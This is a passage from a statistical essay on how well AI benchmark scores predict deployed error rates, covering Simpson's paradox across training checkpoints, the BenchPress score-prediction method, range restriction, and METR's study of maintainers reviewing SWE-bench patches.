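But the buyer can still predict the chosen system's error rate only to within ±10.2 points, the same as for any other system at this correlation. If its score is 1.54 standard deviations above average, which is typical for the top scorer among ten, the 95% interval runs from 5.2% to 25.6%. There is about one chance in five that it is worse than the average system. Another of the ten may well have a lower error rate. The forum post *Why the tails come apart* gives a geometric reason. A correlated cloud of points is roughly an ellipse, which has no sharp corner, so the highest point and the point farthest to the right are usually different.

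Both sides of the argument about tests are right in this buyer's case. The benchmark was worth using to choose a system, but the buyer can't use it to judge whether that system is good enough to deploy.

The gain becomes dependable when many choices are made. Beaton and Barone (1981), in *The Usefulness of Selection Tests in College Admissions*, apply Brogden's reasoning to colleges and give a formula for the chance that a random draw of applicants would do as well as selection by a test. They conclude that random selection seldom beats even a fairly weak test. One system drawn at random from the 20% population would match the expected gain of 4.6 points about 22% of the time. If an organisation used the same benchmark to pick the top ten of 100 systems, ten drawn at random would match the expected result only about once in 500 tries.

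AI buyers may not get this benefit, because many of them look at the same leaderboard and choose the same model. An employer who hires 100 people gets 100 different residuals, which largely cancel. Similarly, if 100 buyers each chose the top scorer from their own ten systems, and all these systems were independent, the average error rate across buyers would almost certainly be between 14% and 17%. But when buyers choose the same model, whatever the benchmark missed about it affects all their deployed systems at once, even though those systems will differ somewhat. A large company that puts one model in 100 departments is probably closer to having made one choice than 100.

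### When one model's own score changes

All these correlations compare different people or different systems, so a developer who plans to raise a model's score by further training can't learn from them how that model's error rate will change.

Kennaway explains this with a scatterplot, on which a population with a positive correlation forms an oval cloud that slopes upwards. If each person contributes many points, measured at different times, each person has a smaller cloud inside the big one. Small ovals that slope in any direction can fill a large oval, so the population's slope doesn't determine the slopes for individuals. Kennaway cites a simulation that William Powers published in 1990, in which every individual's correlation had the opposite sign to the population's. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses a constructed data set with the same property. Across all the students,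 hours of study and grades have a correlation of 0.63, but within every subgroup the correlation is about −0.96. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

In an invented example, three developers each save their AI model at three points in training, called checkpoints, and somebody measures each checkpoint's benchmark score and real-world error rate.

| Model | Benchmark scores | Error rates |
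|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 55, 60 | 24%, 25%, 26% |
| B | 65, 70, 75 | 18%, 19%, 20% |
| C | 80, 85, 90 | 12%, 13%, 14% |

Across all nine checkpoints, the correlation between score and error rate is −0.88, and the regression line predicts 3.4 points fewer errors for every ten points of score. A buyer choosing among the models would therefore do well to use the scores. But each model made more errors in use as its score rose. This might happen if the benchmark gives no credit for answering "I don't know" and training made the models more likely to guess. A developer of model A who relied on the regression line would expect a ten-point increase in score to lower the error rate from 24% to about 21%, but the rate would rise to 26%.

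Real AI data contain milder versions of this. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether a measure of how similarly a model represents two languages predicts how well skill at picking out names in a text carries over from one to the other. The rank correlation was −0.18 when the three models were pooled, but 0.37, 0.51 and 0.60 within the individual models. The pooled correlation was negative because the model with the highest average similarity was also the worst at the task.

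*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) examines how much models' answers depend on the reasoning they write out first. Models relied on that reasoning more in languages where they were less confident, with a correlation of −0.97 across the language averages. The relation disappeared rather than reversing among individual questions within a language, where the correlation was −0.01. Over 216 ways of doing the analysis, the average size of the correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. According to the paper, these results are compatible, since a cause that affects a whole language, such as how little the models know in it, would produce this pattern.

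Subsets of models can behave differently from the whole population too. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with scores on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems. The correlation was about 0.50 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected subset of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size, because bigger models tend to do better on both benchmarks and so pooling small and large models produces a positive correlation. Kennaway had calculated that when the overall correlation is 0.5, one can choose a tenth of the cases so that the correlation among them is −0.94.

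These examples compare groups, questions or subsets, and none follows one model through training. Psychologists have more data on change within an individual, because they can ask the same person for ratings many times. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) compared the two kinds of correlation in six samples. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that the average correlations within individuals differed clearly from those between individuals, and that the variance was up to four times larger within individuals. Fear and avoidance had only positive correlations between people, but the results within people varied much more. One subgroup showed no relation, and a small share of people had a negative one and seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. Some of this variety is probably noise, since each person supplies a limited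 number of ratings, but we shouldn't assume that the population's slope applies to everyone in it.

When a model's score rises during training, the effect on its error rate depends largely on why the score rose. If the developer adds better data and the model becomes more capable in general, the error rate should fall too. Salaudeen and colleagues report that this tends to happen when training raises scores on several benchmarks at once, and a developer needs this kind of evidence, about changes to models. If the developer instead trains the model on problems written to resemble one benchmark, or if the benchmark's answers have leaked into the training data, the score can rise by ten points while the error rate stays the same. The developer would see the same rise in either case, and couldn't use the correlation across finished models to determine which had happened.

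Kennaway concludes that population statistics are irrelevant to how two variables are related within an individual, because nobody needs them when there is enough data on that individual, and they don't help when there isn't. This seems too strong for AI models. A correlation across finished models may be irrelevant, but a developer can save checkpoints of several models, grade a sample of real outputs from each checkpoint, and see whether each model's error rate fell as its score rose. If it fell in 19 models out of 20, that would be a good reason to expect the same of the next model trained in the same way. It would be a weaker reason if the next developer trained specifically to raise the score.

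## Predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its other scores

Predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its other scores should be easier than predicting a deployed system's error rate, because deployment adds users, tools and safeguards that can change the error rate. Benchmark scores also provide far more data, since developers publish dozens of them with each major model. So if a model's known scores leave a wide range of possible values for its score on another benchmark, a buyer should expect the range for real-world error rates to be at least as wide.

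### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated the rank correlation between every pair in a set of 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI also combines benchmarks into a single measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Individual benchmarks have a median rank correlation of 0.90 with this index.

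| What Epoch AI compared | Rank correlation | Approximate PIR |
|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks, different categories (median) | 0.68 | 27% |
| Two benchmarks, all pairs (median) | 0.73 | 32% |
| Two benchmarks, same category (median) | 0.79 | 39% |
| A benchmark and the index (lowest) | 0.46 | 11% |
| A benchmark and the index (median) | 0.90 | 56% |
| A benchmark and the index (highest) | 0.96 | 72% |

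The last column is approximate because the PIR formula requires an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation. This makes little difference if scores on both benchmarks follow a bell curve, since a rank correlation of 0.73 then corresponds to an ordinary one of 0.75, and 0.90 to 0.91. But real scores tend to bunch up. The best models may all score close to 100% on an old benchmark and still differ widely on a new one, so the relationship between the two is curved. Epoch AI used ranks for this reason. Even if two benchmarks ranked every model identically, for a rank correlation of 1, a straight line predicting one score from the other could miss by several points. The percentages are also rough because some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common.

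The correlations with the index are partly circular because Epoch AI builds the index from the same benchmarks. A simplified calculation suggests that this raises the correlation only slightly for a typical benchmark. If 17 benchmarks all have correlations of 0.73 with one another and the index is their simple average, each benchmark has a correlation of 0.86 with the index and 0.84 with the average of the other 16. Most of the rise from 0.73 therefore comes from averaging, which cancels out the peculiarities of individual benchmarks. Epoch AI's index is more complicated than an average, and the circularity could matter more for an unusual benchmark like the one at 0.46. Still, a buyer can probably learn much more from the average of many benchmarks than from any one of them.

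### How BenchPress fills in missing scores

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, presents BenchPress, the most thorough attempt to predict individual scores. BenchPress predicts the missing scores in a table of published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Even after Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight models, the table contained only 2,604 of 11,172 possible scores (23.3%).

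BenchPress first converts each percentage score to its logit, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% becomes nearly four times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%. This is sensible, because the first rise halves the number of failures and the second removes only a tenth of them. It then rescales the logits on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that scores on hard and easy benchmarks are comparable.

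On this scale, the first guess for any missing score is the model's average over its known scores. BenchPress corrects the guess using two numbers for each model, a₁ and a₂, and two for each benchmark, b₁ and b₂:

prediction = model's average + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂.

To find these numbers, BenchPress holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and chooses the models' numbers that best fit the known scores. It then holds the models' numbers fixed, adjusts the benchmarks' numbers, and keeps alternating. A penalty on large numbers keeps it from fitting a handful of scores too closely. Finally, it converts the prediction back to a percentage.

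In an invented example, a model is on average 0.8 standard deviations better than other models, its two numbers are 0.6 and −0.5, and a benchmark's are 0.5 and 0.4. The correction is (0.6 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × 0.4) = 0.10, so the prediction is 0.9 standard deviations above average. If the logits on this benchmark have an average of 0 (a score of 50%) and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted score is 71%, compared with 69% without the correction.

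Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two reasons for using two numbers rather than one or five. First, when they hid known scores and predicted them, the error was lowest with two. Second, in every block of the table they examined that had no gaps, two factors explained over 90% of the variance among models, leaving at most about 32% of the standard deviation unexplained. The first reason is more convincing, because one of the blocks has only six models, and two factors will usually explain most of the differences among so few. In the full table, the first factor is roughly general ability, and all 133 benchmarks depend on it in the same direction. The second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research.

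Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by repeatedly hiding some of each model's scores and predicting them from the rest of the table. The median absolute error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 points for guessing the benchmark's average. This 54% reduction is about what a correlation of 0.89 would give if the scores and prediction errors both followed bell curves.

Some of the remaining error is noise in the published scores, which no method could predict. Rerunning a model on the same questions can change its score by one to three points, and using different testing software can change it by more than five. Several of the mathematics contests in the table have only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

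### A typical error of 4.6 points and an interval of 35

The prediction intervals are much wider than you might expect from a median error of 4.6 points. The middle column below gives the full widths that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report, and the last column gives what the widths would be if the errors followed a bell curve with the same median error.

| Interval | Width for BenchPress (points) | Width under a bell curve (points) |
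|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.6 | 17.6 |
| 90% | 27.0 | 22.6 |
| 95% | 35.4 | 26.9 |

If BenchPress predicts a score of 80%, a 95% interval of this width runs from about 62% to 98%, so the model might fail between about 2% and 38% of the benchmark's tasks.

BenchPress calculates its intervals with conformal prediction, which uses the sizes of past errors directly and doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve. A second, smaller model first gives each prediction a risk score, an estimate of how large its error is likely to be. The risk score is higher when, for example, few scores are known for the benchmark or the model being evaluated, or when several prediction methods disagree. BenchPress then divides each past error by its risk score and finds the value that 90% of these ratios stay below. If that value is 2.7, a new prediction with a risk score of 5 gets a 90% interval of 13.5 points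 either way.

If 90% of past errors were within 2.7 times their risk scores, then 90% of new ones should be too. This works however the errors are distributed, and even with poor risk scores, although the intervals will then be wider than necessary. It requires the new case to resemble the past ones, meaning that if all the cases were ranked by the ratio of error to risk score, the new one would be equally likely to hold any rank. The hidden scores in BenchPress's table meet this condition fairly well. In a test on 23 benchmarks, the 80% intervals contained between 79.8% and 80.0% of the hidden scores.

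The 95% interval is about a third wider than under a bell curve, while the 80% interval is only 11% wider. We should expect this if some scores are much harder to predict than others. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 6 points for four in five predictions and 15 points for the rest. Then the median error is 4.7 points and the three intervals are 18.8, 26.2 and 35.4 points wide, very close to BenchPress's figures. The median mostly reflects the easy predictions, while nearly all the errors outside the 95% interval come from the hard ones. The real mixture must be more complicated, because BenchPress already widens its intervals for risky predictions, but BenchPress can't identify every hard case in advance.

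The logit scale also contributes to this mixture, because an error of 0.3 on that scale is about 7 percentage points when the predicted score is 50% but less than 2 when it is 95%.

The risk scores help a user decide which predictions to rely on. Among the fifth of predictions with the lowest risk, the median error was 1.8 points. A developer could accept those predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest. Predictions for new benchmarks will rarely be in that fifth, because few models have scores on them yet. In the test on 23 benchmarks, the typical 80% interval was 32 points wide when BenchPress had only five other models' scores on a benchmark, compared with 23 points when it had 20.

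### Newly released models

Hiding scores at random is a fairly easy test, because the table still contains models released after the one being predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore also predicted the scores of 27 models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each model, they used only the scores of models released before it and one, five or ten of its own scores. For the typical model, the median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

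These figures understate the prediction errors because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. The clearest case is Grok 3 Beta, which has 21 published scores. When ten are known, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the median is the smallest of the other eleven. The model's reported median error falls from 5.7 points with five known scores to 0.5 with ten.

We can roughly correct for this. A typical model among the 27 has 34 published scores. If ten are known, 29% of its errors are automatically zero, so the reported median is about the 29th percentile of the errors on the 24 scores that BenchPress had to predict. If those errors follow a bell curve, their median would be 1.8 times the reported one, or about 4.6 points. The same correction gives about 9.5 points for one known score and 6.0 for five. Results for the models with the most published scores support this, since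 the zeros affect them least. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each have more than 60 scores, and with ten known, their reported errors are 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points.

So a few known scores make predictions for a new model much better, but going from five to ten probably helps less than the published figures suggest. Another main result is that five well-chosen benchmarks predict the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.9 points. This figure also counts the known scores as zero errors, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks that worked best on this same table. They acknowledge both points.

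Predictions are far worse without any scores. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 written descriptions of tests and asked what GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored on them. Its average error was about 15 points, compared with 21 to 23 points for guessing the overall average. Seven doctoral students who tried a small sample had an average error of about 20 points. These figures aren't directly comparable with BenchPress's, because average errors are larger than median errors and these tests are more varied than those in BenchPress's table. But even one known score is probably more useful to a user than a careful description of the test.

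### Putting models in order, and models that are hard to predict

BenchPress is better at ordering models than at predicting their exact scores, as we should expect from the aptitude tests. On a typical benchmark, it ordered 83.8% of pairs of models correctly. A correlation of 0.87 would give the same percentage under Kennaway's formula, but some of these pairs were easier to order because one of the two scores was already known.

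The predictions put 92.1% of model pairs in the right order when the true scores differed by at least five points. A buyer can't apply this figure directly, because nobody knows how far apart two scores are until both models have taken the test. But it shows that most of the mistakes involve close pairs, as with aptitude tests. Finding the very best models is harder. When BenchPress filled the gaps in a benchmark's ranking, the top tenth of that ranking typically contained 72% of the models that belonged there.

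All these figures are averages over many models, and BenchPress's typical error is about 40 times as large for the hardest model to predict as for the easiest. Some of this difference may be luck, since a model with 15 known scores offers few chances to measure the error. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that weaker models are harder to predict than stronger ones, and that models that write out their reasoning before answering are easier to predict than those that don't. Predictions also got worse when they removed other models with a very similar pattern of scores from the table, though removing all the other models from the same developer had no clear effect.

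A prediction would be especially useful to a buyer considering an unusual model, perhaps from a new developer with its own way of training, because the buyer has little other information about it. But the table probably contains no very similar model. A conformal interval that contains 95% of all the scores can still contain a much smaller share of the scores of models like this one.

### Would more data narrow the intervals?

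An earlier study, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), measured how much of the width of such intervals comes from having too little data. It used the scores of 285 openly available models on 12 benchmarks. Its statistical model assumes that the scores depend on four skills, which the researchers can't observe directly and have to infer. Each skill depends on a language model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, and its family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2.

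The largest models in several families were left out, and their scores were predicted from the smaller models. Nearly all of the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual score. Most intervals were narrow, but they were wide for two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, where scores don't rise steadily with model size.

Cai and colleagues then tested how much of the intervals' width came from errors in the estimated skills and slopes, and how much came from variation that would remain even if those estimates were perfect. They fixed every estimate at its average value, which left only the second source, and simulated the scores again. The intervals stayed almost as wide, so scores for more models of the same kind would have narrowed them very little.

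The remaining variation may still be predictable from information that this statistical model cannot use. For example, two models of the same size and family can differ because of what was in their training data. In BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested one kind of extra information, the names of the models and benchmarks. When they asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from the scores of similar models, its median error was 4.7 points without the names and 3.5 points with them. GPT-5.5 may have remembered some of the published results, so part of this improvement could be recall rather than prediction.

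More data of the same kind has improved BenchPress's predictions only slightly. An update in August 2026 increased the number of scores from 2,604 to 4,905, and the median error fell from 4.63 to 4.43 points. The update also added new models and benchmarks, some of which may be harder to predict, so the two errors aren't directly comparable.

### When every candidate is a good model

Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend on which models each benchmark includes. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are much closer in ability, so another benchmark could more easily rank them differently. The models on a buyer's shortlist are usually more like this second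 group.

This is range restriction, and we can calculate its effect. Let S be the standard deviation of the scores, b the slope of the regression line and e the residual standard deviation. The predictions then have a variance of b²S² and the residuals have a variance of e², so

r² = b²S² / (b²S² + e²).

Now suppose the buyer considers only models with high scores, and the standard deviation of their scores is u × S, where u is less than 1. If the relationship is a straight line with the same spread around it everywhere, then choosing models by their scores changes neither b nor e. Only S changes, to uS. If we measure the outcome in units of its original standard deviation, b²S² is r² and e² is 1 − r², so the new correlation is

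r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

In 1903, Karl Pearson published the standard correction for how selecting a group changes a correlation. The R documentation for *rangeCorrection* gives it in the opposite direction, from the correlation in a selected group to an estimate for the whole population.

For r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the new correlation is 0.27/√0.263, or 0.53. The PIR falls from 56% to 15%.

| Correlation among all models | Spread of scores halved (u = 0.5) | Spread cut to 0.3 |
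|---|---|---|
| 0.73 (PIR 32%) | 0.47 (PIR 12%) | 0.31 (PIR 5%) |
| 0.90 (PIR 56%) | 0.72 (PIR 30%) | 0.53 (PIR 15%) |
| 0.95 (PIR 69%) | 0.84 (PIR 45%) | 0.67 (PIR 26%) |

Data on people agree with the formula. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses the scores of several hundred people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. It reports that the correlation between the two scores is 0.66 in the whole group and 0.43 among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT. The standard deviation of SAT scores among those high scorers is 0.51 times that of the whole group, and from this ratio the formula gives a correlation of 0.41.

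Two benchmarks can be less correlated in one group of models than in another even though predictions are equally accurate in both. Suppose scores on a second benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and a correlation of 0.9 with the first benchmark. Someone who knows nothing about a model can predict its second score to within 39 points either way, with 95% confidence. Knowing its first score reduces this to 17 points. Someone who already knows that the model is one of the current leaders, a group in which the first scores vary only 0.3 times as much, can predict the second score to within 20 points before seeing the first score, and to within the same 17 points after. The PIR is 56% for the first person and 15% for the second, because knowing that the model was a leader had already removed most of the uncertainty that the first score would have removed.

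BenchPress has produced a similar contrast with real scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied it to two other collections, the HELM leaderboard and Every Eval Ever, and its median error was 2.9 points on both. Guessing each benchmark's median score gave an error of 4.1 points on HELM and 7.0 on Every Eval Ever, so BenchPress reduced the error by 30% on HELM and 59% on Every Eval Ever. The two collections cover different models and benchmarks, and the nearly equal errors may be a coincidence. But someone who saw only the percentages would probably think BenchPress was much less accurate on HELM.

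Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* lists three conditions that the formula requires: a straight-line relationship, an equal spread of residuals at every score, and selection by the score alone. AI models probably don't meet the second condition. BenchPress predicts strong models more accurately than weak ones, so the residuals among the leaders may be smaller than average. If so, the correlation among the leaders would fall less than the table suggests. The third condition fails if buyers also reject models for reasons that the score doesn't reflect, such as bad experiences with an earlier version.

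Selection can also make the better of two benchmarks look like the worse one. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) gives an example of two tests that correlate at 0.50 and 0.45 with job performance. If an employer accepts only the top tenth of scorers on the first test, the correlations among those accepted are 0.23 and 0.31. The first correlation falls more because the employer has already used most of that test's information. Similarly, a buyer could draw up a shortlist from a popular leaderboard, find that its scores barely predict which finalist works best, and conclude that some other benchmark is a better guide. The other benchmark may well be more useful for choosing among the finalists, but it could be worse for drawing up the next shortlist.

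A buyer can avoid much of this confusion by asking for the residual standard deviation in percentage points, measured on models similar to the candidates. Unlike the correlation, it doesn't automatically fall when the candidates have similar scores, and the buyer can compare it with the range they would have guessed without the benchmark.

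## Coding benchmark scores and the decisions of project maintainers

A March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, comes closer to real use than studies that predict one benchmark score from another. METR asked maintainers of three software projects whether they would accept patches (code changes) that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Even after METR adjusted for good human patches that the same maintainers rejected, the acceptance rate for the AI patches was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

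### What the tests check and what maintainers check

Each SWE-bench Verified task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that an open-source project has already dealt with. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. An automatic grader then runs two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which checks that it hasn't broken unrelated functions. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

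A maintainer, who decides what goes into a project's code, also considers cases that the tests don't cover and whether other people can work with the new code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to send all warnings through one new logging function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same message either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The task's grading criteria treat this as a reason to reject the patch.

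METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the grader. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged into their code. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They ignored missing tests, which favored the models.

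The table shows how the five models scored with the automatic grader. The last two columns give each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that METR estimates the model completes half the time.

| Model | Issues passed, of 95 | Approximate score | Time horizon, grader | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 32% | 4 min | 2 min |
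| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 54% | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 63% | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 64% | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 66% | 50 min | 8 min |

### A gap of 24 points, or 35

METR counted a patch as a success only if it passed the grader and a maintainer accepted it. By this measure, the average model's success rate was 34.9 percentage points below its benchmark score (standard error 2.2). The average score was about 57%, so maintainers would have merged patches for only about 22% of the issues.

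But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all had passed the grader and the projects had actually merged them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that 100% means maintainers accepted the model's patches as often as the human ones. This raises the average merge rate to about 33% and reduces the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

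The adjustment is sensible but rough. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted one bad patch in ten, the gap would be about 28 points. The 68% is uncertain too, because it comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty.

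A buyer whose engineers review every patch will probably see a rate closer to the unadjusted one, because those engineers will also reject some good patches. The adjusted rate is better for comparing a model with human developers.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues. Only one of the issues had a valid patch that the grader had rejected. OpenAI found this kind of error much more often. Its engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't reliably solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the issue never mentioned. The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%.

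The two checks don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model tended to fail and METR didn't choose its 31 patches at random. METR's correction for one wrong rejection in 27 hardly changes the gap. But with so few issues, the true rate of wrong rejections could be nearly one in five, which would roughly halve the adjusted gap.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 turned many outright failures into patches whose only fault was poor code quality, so its merge rate barely rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker in that respect than the Anthropic models. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul says in LeadDev's *AI-generated code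 passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that whether style is good or bad is a matter of the maintainer's opinion. A buyer who only needs working code could reasonably exclude some of these rejections from the error count, but not those where the patch failed to fix the issue.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. METR estimates that it widened by 15.5 points a year before adjustment (standard error 4.6) and by 9.6 points after (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the adjusted estimate fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The gap shrank in scikit-learn.

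Even if the gap did grow, that wouldn't necessarily mean newer models write less acceptable code. The five models' benchmark scores rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had rejected the same 42% of passing patches from every model, the gap would still have grown by about 12 points a year, because newer models produced more passing patches.

### A perfect correlation with the wrong error rate

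A level shift, meaning a constant gap between score and outcome, doesn't change the correlation. For example, adding ten points of error to each of systems A to E would leave it the same. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change it either. The next table applies both changes to the real benchmark scores. The merge rates are invented, but their averages are close to METR's adjusted average.

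| Model | Benchmark score | Merge rate if always 24 points lower | Merge rate if always 58% of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 8% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 30% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 40% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| A new model | 80% | 56% | 46% |

Apart from rounding, the correlation between score and merge rate is 1 in both columns, and the PIR is 100%. But a buyer who read Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 66% as an error rate of 34% would be badly wrong, because maintainers would reject, or the grader would fail, 58% of its patches in one column and 62% in the other. The PIR applies only to a buyer who has the regression line as well as the benchmark score.

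The error from taking scores at face value has two parts:

average squared error = (average gap)² + variance of the gaps.

If the gaps average 24 points and have a standard deviation of 6, the typical error is √(24² + 6²), or 24.7 points. If the gap were identical for every model, the error would still be 24 points. A better correlation would therefore help this buyer little until somebody measures the gap.

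High correlations in other coding studies also do not measure any such gap. *SWE-Together* (2026) compared seven models on 109 interactive coding tasks and found a correlation of −0.92 between their success rates and how often a user had to correct them. The stronger models clearly needed less correction, but the exact correlation is uncertain with only seven models.

### Correcting the gap with past models

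If somebody has measured merge rates for past models, regression can correct both kinds of error. The line is

predicted merge rate = a + b × score.

A constant gap of 24 points gives a = −24 and b = 1, and a constant share of 58% gives a = 0 and b = 0.58. Regression estimates a and b from the data, so we don't need to know in advance which is right, but the estimates are poor with only five models.

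Even if the five models' true merge rates lay exactly on a line, the measured rates would not, because each comes from about 95 issues. Each adjusted rate has a standard error of about 6 points, or somewhat less because the models attempted the same issues. If we use 6 points as the residual standard deviation, the small-sample formula gives a 95% prediction interval of about 28 points either way for a new model that scores 80% and is measured on as many issues. That margin is larger than the 24-point gap we wanted to correct. With 50 models whose scores had the same spread, the margin would be about 13 points.

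The slope depends heavily on one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is 24 points below the average of the five, while the others are all within 11 points of that average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore contributes 71% of the sum of squares in the slope's denominator. The regression is mostly a comparison between one old model and four newer ones, which have the same range-restriction problem as a buyer's shortlist.

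*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog reply from Entropic Thoughts, shows how little can be concluded from five models. It tested three ways of predicting merge rates from release dates, predicting each model's rate from those of the other four. The average squared error was 0.0129 for a straight line that rises over time, 0.0117 for a single step upwards, and 0.0100 for a constant rate. The reply concludes that models hadn't become better at programming for over a year.

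These errors correspond to typical misses of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 points, so no method was much better than another. The test also puts the rising line at a disadvantage, because predicting Claude 3.5 Sonnet means extending the line back to mid-2024 from four models released within about seven months of each other, and a small error in any model's merge rate can change the slope a lot. The constant rate, which had the smallest error, would also mean no improvement since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the reply itself describes a possible step up in late 2024. It seems safer to conclude that the data from these five models can't show whether merge rates were rising.

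The time horizons suggest that some of the deviations from a line are real. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 had nearly equal scores and similar time horizons when the automatic grader judged their code, but when maintainers judged it, GPT-5's horizon was half as long as Claude Opus 4's. Across the five models, the correlation between the logarithms of the two horizons is about 0.6. That figure is rough, because METR warns that the horizon estimates are unstable when the benchmark's tasks cover such a narrow range of lengths. Still, GPT-5's weaker code quality, which its benchmark score did not reflect, would explain such a difference.

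### Noise in the maintainers' decisions

A maintainer who sees the same patch on two days might accept it once and reject it once. This kind of noise lowers the observed correlation even when the benchmark predicts the true merge rate well. Write

measured merge rate = true merge rate + noise,

and suppose the noise has nothing to do with the benchmark score. The measured rate then rises with the score just as the true rate does, but it varies more, because the variance of the noise adds to the variance of the true rates. The reliability of the measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between models:

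reliability = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of noise).

The observed correlation is

observed r = true r × √reliability.

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this formula in 1904, with a second factor that corrects for noise in the score. A buyer should leave out that factor, because the buyer has to predict from the score as it is. Correcting for noise in the outcome makes sense because the buyer wants to know the system's long-run error rate rather than its error rate on a small sample of patches.

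The next table uses two invented figures, a true correlation of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 10 points for the models' true adjusted merge rates. The noise is what chance would produce at METR's average merge rate.

| Issues per model | Standard error of a merge rate (points) | Observed r | PIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 0.15 | 1% |
| 20 | 14 | 0.56 | 17% |
| 95 | 6 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 500 | 3 | 0.92 | 60% |
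| No limit | 0 | 0.95 | 69% |

With 20 issues per model, this benchmark might look like a poor guide to maintainers' decisions, mostly because the measured acceptance rates are noisy. The noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of issues, because lucky acceptances tend to offset unlucky rejections.

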